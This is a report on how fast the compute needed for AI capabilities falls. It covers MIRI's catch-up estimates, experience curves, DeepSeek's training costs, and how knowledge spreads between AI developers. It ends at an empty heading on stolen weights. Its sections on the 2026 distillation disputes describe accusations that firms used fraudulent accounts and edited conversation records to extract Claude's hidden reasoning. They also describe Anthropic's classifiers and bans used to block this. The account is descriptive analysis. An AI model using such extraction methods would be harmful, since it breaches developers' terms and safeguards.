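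*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis used models from 2023 to 2025 and a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on that index, it identified the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast that minimum fell. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold.

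The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate came from two models released about a week apart. xAI trained Grok 3 with an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached the same level with far less. Grok 3 had used much more compute than that score required, so the rate greatly overstates how much algorithms improved in that week.

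Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, raised this as a general objection. He argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, and that their developers had used more compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up with such a model would then be much easier than catching up with a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and a single rate would describe neither case. When MIRI's analyst repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the change in the average was large for removing two data points.

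The two sides ended fairly close. Shah agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catching up. MIRI's analyst predicted that developers would need about 20 times less compute to match one DeepSeek model's score a year later, and Shah's forecast implied about 13 times less. Shah warned that even the lower figure would probably overstate real progress, since developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar direct comparison in an appendix. Their median was around 10-fold, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they considered the method unreliable.

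The median seems a safer summary than the mean, since a few extreme slopes can greatly shift the mean. A reasonable reading is that the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls by roughly 10- to 20-fold a year, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

However, higher running costs offset part of this saving in training. MIRI's analysis compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The older, Qwen2.5-72B, took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. The newer, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was more capable and took about 7.8 × 10^23, eleven times fewer. But the newer model reasons at length, and running it through the whole index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. This difference matters to a follower that wants to sell the capability to millions of customers, though not to one that only wants to show that it has it.

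Prices per token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes) do not reflect such differences. By MIRI's weighting, the price per token at a fixed capability fell 82-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of completing the same tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

### Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute

Estimates of efficiency depend on knowing how much compute each model used, which frontier developers rarely publish. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some of this information on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that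 public estimates had typically been too high. California's AI safety law, SB 53, treats models trained with more than 10^26 operations as frontier models.

Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. But Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need large amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data.

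Anthropic knows its own compute, so this is better evidence than any outside estimate, but it is incomplete. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that the company did not say how much each new technique had contributed. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. He also cut his estimate of the compute for an earlier Claude series, Opus 4.x, by about half. He had based that estimate partly on the likely profit margins on serving the series.

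If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, their estimate of the yearly efficiency gain does not change, because the error cancels out when they compare one year with the next. An error that grows over time does not fully cancel out, so it distorts the estimate.

In the formula that Ho and colleagues used, a rise of 0.55 units a year equals the effect of multiplying compute 26-fold with unchanged methods, since e^(0.55/0.168) is about 26. Better methods must account for whatever part of that rise compute does not explain. If compute grew 5-fold a year, efficiency improved about 5-fold (slightly less than the published 6-fold, because of small differences in the data). If compute grew only 2-fold, efficiency improved 13-fold, and better methods were responsible for almost 80 percent of the progress instead of about half. So if outsiders' estimates of compute have become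 more inflated in recent years, outsiders have underestimated algorithmic progress, which would fit Kaplan's account.

In a catch-up comparison, the same mistake can have the opposite effect, because overestimating the leader's compute makes catching up look easier than it was. Suppose outsiders estimate that a leader's model used 4 × 10^25 operations when it used 10^25, and a follower with well-documented compute matches it a year later with 2.5 × 10^24. The follower appears to have needed 16 times less compute, when it actually needed 4 times less.

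Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the published rates for closed models should be treated with more caution, but it does not directly correct the existing studies, because his figure concerns models from 2026. The data behind the sixfold estimate end in mid-November 2025, as Epoch AI notes, and MIRI published its analysis that December.

### What a rival six months behind would pay

Suppose a leader trains a new model and a rival tries to match it some time later, using all the improvements that have appeared since. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year and the rival is t years behind, it needs this share of the leader's training compute:

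share = r^(-t)

For a delay of six months, t is 0.5, so the share is one divided by the square root of r.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 76% | 58% | 33% |
| 6-fold | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 16-fold | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 60-fold | 36% | 13% | 2% |

If the leader's training run cost $500 million, a rival six months behind would pay about $204 million to match it if training efficiency improved 6-fold a year, $125 million at 16-fold and $65 million at 60-fold. Cheaper chips would lower each figure by nearly a fifth, if the rival can get them.

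By then the leader has usually moved on to a new model. Frontier compute is growing 5-fold a year, so a model trained six months later would take about 2.2 times as much compute as the last. The rival's 41 percent of the old run is then only 18 percent of the new one. A much poorer company can match the leader's previous model, but it will still be behind when it does.

The rival's total costs fall more slowly than its compute bill. Suppose a leader spent $1 billion developing a model, including $400 million on staff, a share within the range that Cottier and colleagues found. If a rival needs an equally expensive team, and all its other costs shrink in line with its training compute, it pays about $645 million at a 6-fold gain and $477 million at 60-fold. A tenfold faster rate therefore lowers the total by only about a quarter.

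Using less compute may also reduce the benefit of each improvement. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A developer uses 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, with better methods. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10^25 operations, the new methods might have matched what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, which would make them only 2.5 times as efficient. A rival that trains at a fraction of the leader's scale could therefore benefit less from the same methods, and would need more compute than the table suggests.

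This calculation assumes that the rival can use the improvements. If the leader keeps them secret, the same rates determine the size of its advantage. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, a rival whose methods are six months out of date needs 2.4 times the leader's compute to match the leader's current model. It needs 4 times as much at a 16-fold yearly gain and almost 8 times at 60-fold. Fast algorithmic progress can therefore help either side, depending on how much of it leaks. MIRI's figures show that some developers catch up cheaply, but they don't show whether a particular rival could do so against a particular leader.

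The percentages also leave out failed experiments, because the compute estimates cover only the training of the finished model. The leader had to pay for many smaller runs that failed, and a follower may be able to skip them.

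## Do AI costs fall because of experience or for other reasons?

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a developer needs a sixth of the training compute that the same capability required a year earlier. If AI follows an experience curve, developers need less compute because of what they learned from their earlier work. But their output has also grown rapidly every year, so anything that improves with time will seem to improve with experience.

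### Two laws that fit the same data

Wright's law makes cost depend on cumulative output. Its main rival is a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however much anyone produces. (The original Moore's law was a prediction about computer chips.)

Suppose cumulative output x starts at x0 and grows exponentially at a rate r. Wright's law then turns into a law about time:

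c = c1·x^(-b), where x = x0·e^(rt)

c = (c1·x0^(-b))·e^(-brt)

The part in parentheses is constant, so cost falls exponentially at rate m = b·r. Conversely, if cost falls at rate m for reasons unrelated to experience, a plot of cost against cumulative output will still show a perfect experience curve, with b = m/r.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined how often this happens, using yearly data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, beer and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they picked a date in the past, fitted several laws to the data up to that date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

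A law based only on annual output, a proxy for economies of scale, made worse short-term forecasts. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that experience matters in addition to scale. They also tried a formula with one term for experience and another for time. It fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison. When two variables rise together, many ways of dividing the effect between them fit the past data, and most of these fail on new data.

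Even the good laws give only rough forecasts. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020. The typical error was a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and a factor of five for 2030.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison for 51 technologies with a different statistical method in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, and Wright's law was again only slightly better than a time trend. The example of solar panels shows why the two perform so similarly. Solar panel prices fell about 11 percent a year while cumulative production grew about 37 percent a year, and the learning rate was 23 percent. Wright's law predicts a yearly fall of 0.1209 in the logarithm of the price, and the time trend alone predicts 0.1213.

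Dividing one trend by another can also give absurd results. Lafond and colleagues included milk, for which they had a measure of performance rather than cost. Performance improved by about 2 percent a year, but cumulative output grew by only 0.7 percent, so the implied learning rate is 83 percent per doubling. Dairy farmers do not learn four times as fast as chip makers. At that rate of growth a doubling takes about a century, and the formula credits experience with everything that improved in the meantime. (Part of the effect comes from how Lafond and colleagues estimated the milk produced before their data began.)

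Researchers can tell the two laws apart only in cases where output stops growing at a steady rate. If solar production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. The Second World War provided such a case, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used it in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* to estimate their roughly equal split between experience and time.

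AI has had no comparable interruption. A slowdown in spending on compute would be the closest equivalent, but it might not show whether experience lowers costs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled such a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. On that assumption, algorithms would also improve more slowly during a slowdown, even if developers learned nothing from producing and selling models.

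### The learning rate that AI data imply

We can still calculate what the learning rate would be if experience were the only cause. The best-documented measure of output is training compute, which has grown about 5-fold a year. Steady growth of this kind makes the running total grow 5-fold a year as well, which is 2.3 doublings. With efficiency improving 6-fold a year:

b = log(6) / log(5) = 1.11

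learning rate = 1 - 2^(-1.11) = 54 percent

Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of about 20 percent for memory chips. The learning rate for AI depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. It would be 38 percent if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and 70 percent at MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year.

It also depends on what we count as output. According to estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI companies nearly double their staff each year. Research input as a whole, which combines staff with compute for experiments, grows about 3.2-fold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and total compute capacity 2.6-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold. If each of these rates continued, a 6-fold yearly gain in efficiency would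 imply the following learning rates:

| What counts as output | Yearly growth | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | 54% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 56% |
| Research input | 3.2-fold | 66% |
| Total compute capacity | 2.6-fold | 73% |
| Training data | 2.5-fold | 74% |
| Staff | 2-fold | 83% |

A finished training run is the closest equivalent to an airplane, but it fits Wright's law worst. Suppose a developer trains four large models every year. Its total rises from 8 to 12 in the third year and from 12 to 16 in the fourth. A 6-fold gain in each of those years would imply a learning rate of 95 percent and then 99 percent. Wright's law requires a constant rate, so it fails if we count runs.

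The number of experiments is probably the best measure of what a research team has learned, but developers rarely publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. If several developers published such figures for several years, researchers could check whether the developers that ran more experiments improved faster.

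The gap between 54 and 20 percent suggests that experience is not the only cause. If AI developers learned at the chip makers' rate, 2.3 doublings a year would improve efficiency only 1.7-fold, and other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of 3.6.

Chip making shows how such a gap can arise. In the data Lafond and colleagues used, DRAM prices fell 38 percent per doubling and transistor prices 45 percent. Irwin and Klenow estimated how much firms learned from making one generation of chip. These longer series cover the whole industry across many generations, so they include the benefits of new designs and better equipment, as the AI figure of 54 percent does. That figure looks high compared with those for DRAM and transistors, but not extraordinary.

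Comparing companies gives another reason for doubt. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by the time of the safety report, but Kaplan disclosed that some of Anthropic's frontier models used fewer. A developer can evidently have very efficient methods without doing the largest runs. Developers may still learn from experiments, whose compute is not counted in the figures for finished models.

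### Why a scaling law is not an experience curve

AI researchers have power laws of their own, called scaling laws, which look much like Wright's. A scaling law relates the compute of a single training run to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data, a widely used version is approximately:

loss = L0 + A / C^0.17

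Here C is the run's compute, A is a constant, and L0 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each doubling of C cuts the loss above L0 by about 11 percent.

Suppose a developer completes a training run and then repeats it with the same methods. The scaling law predicts an equally good model for the same amount of compute, whereas an experience curve predicts that the second model would be cheaper because the developer had already made one. A scaling law therefore describes how much a model improves with a larger run, and it would hold even if the developer learned nothing from earlier runs.

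With fixed methods, the compute needed to reach a given loss doesn't change, so a scaling law cannot explain a 6-fold yearly improvement in efficiency. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) calls the classical law static for this reason and adds a term for how often efficiency doubles. A 6-fold yearly gain is about 2.6 doublings a year.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, nevertheless treats the two kinds of curve as one. He writes that an engineer planning a large language model is using "Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft." His argument rests on a simple model in which a learner meets one situation after another and masters each the first time it occurs. After t trials, the chance that the next situation is still unfamiliar is:

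unfamiliar share = sum over all situations of p·(1 - p)^t

where p is the probability of each situation. If all situations are equally likely, the share falls exponentially. If a few are common and a great many are rare, it falls as a power law, because the learner soon masters the common ones and then meets new ones less and less often. When the probability of the k-th most common situation is proportional to 1/k^2, for example, the unfamiliar share falls roughly with the square root of the number of trials.

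Novikov notes that researchers derived the same formula from assembly and repair work and, independently, from neural networks. This is a good explanation of why the curves have similar shapes, but the learners are different. Workers and managers in an aircraft factory carry what they learn to the next plane. In a training run, the network learns, and if the developer then trains a new one from scratch, only what the staff learned carries over.

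Other parts of Novikov's paper also count against merging the two. He defines iterative learning as repeated practice under constant conditions with a fixed goal, whereas AI developers keep changing their methods and models. He classes the relation between resources and loss as a control problem, and warns against confusing different kinds of learning curve. He also shows that three different mechanisms can produce the same power law, and concludes that a system's inner workings can't be inferred from the shape of its curve. By the same reasoning, a shared shape doesn't show that an AI developer gains experience as an aircraft factory does.

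A third kind of curve, easily confused with the other two, plots pretraining loss by date. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one for their models in late 2026. As Kaplan notes, this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. It can still fall because of larger runs or better methods, and plotting it by date does not separate the two.

### Better data, better models and larger runs

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the output growth left after accounting for labor and capital. The unexplained improvement can include experience, planned research, better data and measurement error. Two studies have tried to separate these components.

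*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates improvements in training data from improvements in model design and training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for an open model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

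At the largest budget, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below 6-fold, but the experiment left out reinforcement learning and anything developers had kept secret.

The data changed a great deal over the period. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to select the text most likely to improve a model.

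Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made larger runs possible by preventing unstable training or memory shortages, and their small runs could not show that benefit. They also expect careful filtering to help large models less than small ones, because large models have more capacity to spare for poor text and because a developer that filters too strictly has to train on the same text many times. Their benchmark scores were also noisy.

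In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most removals less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together achieved only 7.9-fold because some overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at this scale stayed below 100-fold.

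The missing gains seem to come from methods that work better in larger runs. The most important was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer produced a 352-fold gain.

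The other improvement of this kind corrected mistaken advice that Kaplan and others gave in 2020. Working partly from small models, they had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Google DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that following the new advice produced a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

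Measured efficiency can rise even when nobody has discovered anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that differ only in size. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the yearly improvement by that comparison is zero.

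This improvement is an economy of scale, which a newcomer with enough money can buy. It could easily look like learning from experience, because cumulative compute rises at the same time.

The result is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how quickly the LSTM improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effect of data, and they stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. But their findings are compatible with those of Patel and Han, whose comparison began after the switch to the Transformer. Both studies found that the many smaller changes to model design since then saved only a modest amount of compute in small runs.

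### Practice, research and cheaper chips

The contribution of chip makers is the easiest to estimate. If training efficiency improves 6-fold a year and a dollar buys 49 percent more computing performance each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 18 percent of that fall. If we assume that AI developers learn by doing at the chip makers' rate of 20 percent per doubling, this learning accounts for another 24 percent. The remaining 58 percent would come from research, better data and larger runs.

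The figure for practice is an assumption because no study has measured it for AI, but the known sources of progress also suggest that research contributed more. Google researchers developed the Transformer as a research project. Better data came from building and testing filters, and the 2022 correction came from experiments designed to answer a specific question. Unlike the B-17's falling labor hours, none of these advances was a by-product of making and selling more of the same thing.

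Henderson's advice to sell cheaply and win customers early therefore does not apply directly to frontier AI, because serving more answers gives a company no practice at training models. Sales may bring in useful data and money for research, but a rival with wealthy investors can pay for the same experiments without having those customers.

Learning by doing probably matters most in very large training runs. Patel and Han describe how, as runs grow, problems appear with memory, communication between chips and stability, which engineers must solve before the next increase in size. Gundlach and colleagues add that some valuable methods show little benefit in small tests, so a developer may have to train at large scale to learn which ones work. An experienced team may also avoid some failed runs, and estimates of efficiency don't include that saving.

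## How much of what a leading developer learns reaches its rivals?

In the earlier two-firm example, a spillover share s of one third removed about half of the leader's cost advantage. Nobody has measured s for frontier AI, but there is evidence on most of the channels through which knowledge leaks, and some of them can carry it to rivals within weeks.

### Papers, staff and suppliers

Published research reaches the most developers. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google had described in a paper. Leaders also learn from followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions two methods from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. DeepSeek published both, so richer rivals can use them too.

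An open-weight model reveals more than most papers, because anyone can inspect its design, run it and train it further. But developers rarely release the training data, which Patel and Han found to be the main source of efficiency gains in small runs. A rival that downloads the model therefore benefits from the developer's work on data but lacks the means to repeat it.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Epoch AI doubts that such moves help poorer developers much on balance, because richer ones hire from them too. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.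 Among the leading American companies, which can all pay well, the exchange is probably more even. No public data show how much knowledge a typical move transfers.

Suppliers also spread knowledge. A better chip from Nvidia improves the efficiency of every developer that can buy it, and firms that sell training data see what several competing developers are working on. When Meta bought nearly half of one such firm, Scale AI, in 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities to Meta.

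### Knowing that something works

Epoch AI suspects that once one AI developer shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into repeating it. Similarly, runners had long tried to run a mile in under four minutes, and after Roger Bannister did it in 1954, others soon followed.

The best-documented case of a leader's knowledge reaching its rivals is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute. The team published on the same day that DeepMind released the full details.

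Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Even if that is true, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its head start was longer than two weeks.

Rivals learn from an announcement of this kind that a search can succeed, which makes the expense easier to justify. They may still have to do much of the searching themselves.

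### Do followers save on experiments?

A follower that knew exactly what had worked could skip the leader's failed experiments and pay only for the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much that might save. It compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which had to disclose their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026.

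The companies did not publish the cost of their final runs. Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of operations each released model took to train:

cost of a run = operations / operations a chip performs per hour × price per chip-hour

The analysis assumes that chips run well below their theoretical maximum and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent. It matches each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research before they release it.

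| | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The last two columns follow from the first two. "Everything else" includes experiments, basic research, generating training data, and models that were never released.

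For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. MiniMax looks like a follower that saves on exploration, while Z.ai looks much like OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and the estimates are fragile. The share of MiniMax's research compute spending that went to final runs depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding the cost of training Hailuo lowers that share to about 12 percent, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from others, so its true total may be higher.

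Even precise shares would be hard to interpret. A follower that avoids the leader's mistakes may spend the savings on its own experiments, which would leave the ratio unchanged despite a large spillover. The figures do show that neither follower could simply copy a recipe and train. A follower that could, and that needed a final run as large as OpenAI's, would save about 90 percent of the leader's research compute.

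### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek became the best-known example of a low-cost follower. It released a general model, V3, in December 2024 and followed a month later with R1, which it built on V3. R1 came close to o1 on several math and programming benchmarks, and DeepSeek gave away the weights. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

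DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave the figure that drew attention, a training cost of $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which the report priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered only V3's own training, and the report stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the extra reinforcement learning for R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that reinforcement learning at $294,000.

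DeepSeek has not published its total research spending. If its final run used the same share of research compute as final runs at the three companies above, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, but learning to make such a model could cost far more than the headline figure.

Rivals explained the low cost in different ways. In an essay that January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that it was close to what the normal trend of falling prices would lead one to expect, since DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, the specific accusation was that DeepSeek had tricked OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning.

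NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (September 2026) repeats the accusation and calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. The advisory lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1. But several of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

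On rough estimates, the efficiency trend explains only part of the gap in training compute between R1 and o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was seven months older than V3, the model R1 was built on. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, seven months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.8. At MIRI's catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the factor would be 5. The rest of the gap could come from distillation, DeepSeek's own engineering, or an overestimate of o1's compute. Outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's compute, so they may have overestimated o1's too.

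### How much distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to possible next tokens. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide most of these probabilities, so their rivals train on the model's text instead. This works surprisingly well with little data. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models from R1 with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's count.

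The students were models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On AIME, a math contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Alibaba had already pretrained all the students on trillions of tokens, so the 4 billion tokens added a skill to an existing, expensive model.

Epoch AI found only patchy evidence on broader capabilities and concluded, with little confidence, that distillation can multiply a follower's effective compute several times. The gain can be far larger for a single skill such as math. If the gain were 3-fold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have the equivalent of only 30% of the leader's compute.

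Lambert sees further limits. Outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make the student worse, and finding out which ones help is itself a research problem. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to learn from its own attempts, so a follower can't replace them with text from someone else's model, and generating them is most of the cost.

Distillation offers a way around a shortage of chips. A developer that cannot buy enough chips can pay to use a rival's model to generate or clean its training data, which amounts to renting the rival's compute.

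### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts. In June, Anthropic accused operators connected with Alibaba of a campaign with 28.8 million exchanges, and its September report raised the numbers again. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected most of the later figures:

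| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

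The Alibaba traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

MiniMax's campaign shows how fast this channel can be. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was monitoring the campaign, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival could therefore begin learning from a model within a day of its release, though turning the data into a finished model takes longer.

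Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. The three US agencies called it the core of the accused companies' strategy. In February, Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he did not think distillation was crucial to Chinese developers' results.

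China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic also calls the method legitimate, but objects to fraudulent accounts and violations of terms of use.

All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and a count of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved. Benchmarks cannot settle the question either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger defenses, reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount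 of data from Claude Fable 5. But SCSP concedes that scores alone cannot separate a Chinese company's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

### Can a developer close the channel?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. The measures mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is what distillers most want. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that new accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation, as attackers had done to help extract hidden reasoning. A classifier blocks suspicious requests, which Anthropic still charges for, and the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

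Anthropic also compared training a student model on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 with training it on summaries of that reasoning. The student solved 80.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, when trained on the full reasoning, and 71.8 percent when trained on the summaries. Hiding the full reasoning therefore removed some of the benefit of distillation, but we would need the student's score before distillation to calculate what share.

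Defenses that greatly reduce the data a rival collects may reduce what it learns by less. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the low end of Lambert's range for the earlier campaigns, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. If defenses blocked 99 percent of that, the remaining 15 billion would still be nearly four times what DeepSeek needed to make its small reasoning models. This doesn't prove that the defenses fail, because the remaining data may be of worse quality and a frontier model needs more data than a small one.

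The defenses also cost money, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away requests totaling trillions of tokens. If other developers don't do the same, distillers can buy from them instead.

### Stolen weights and methods

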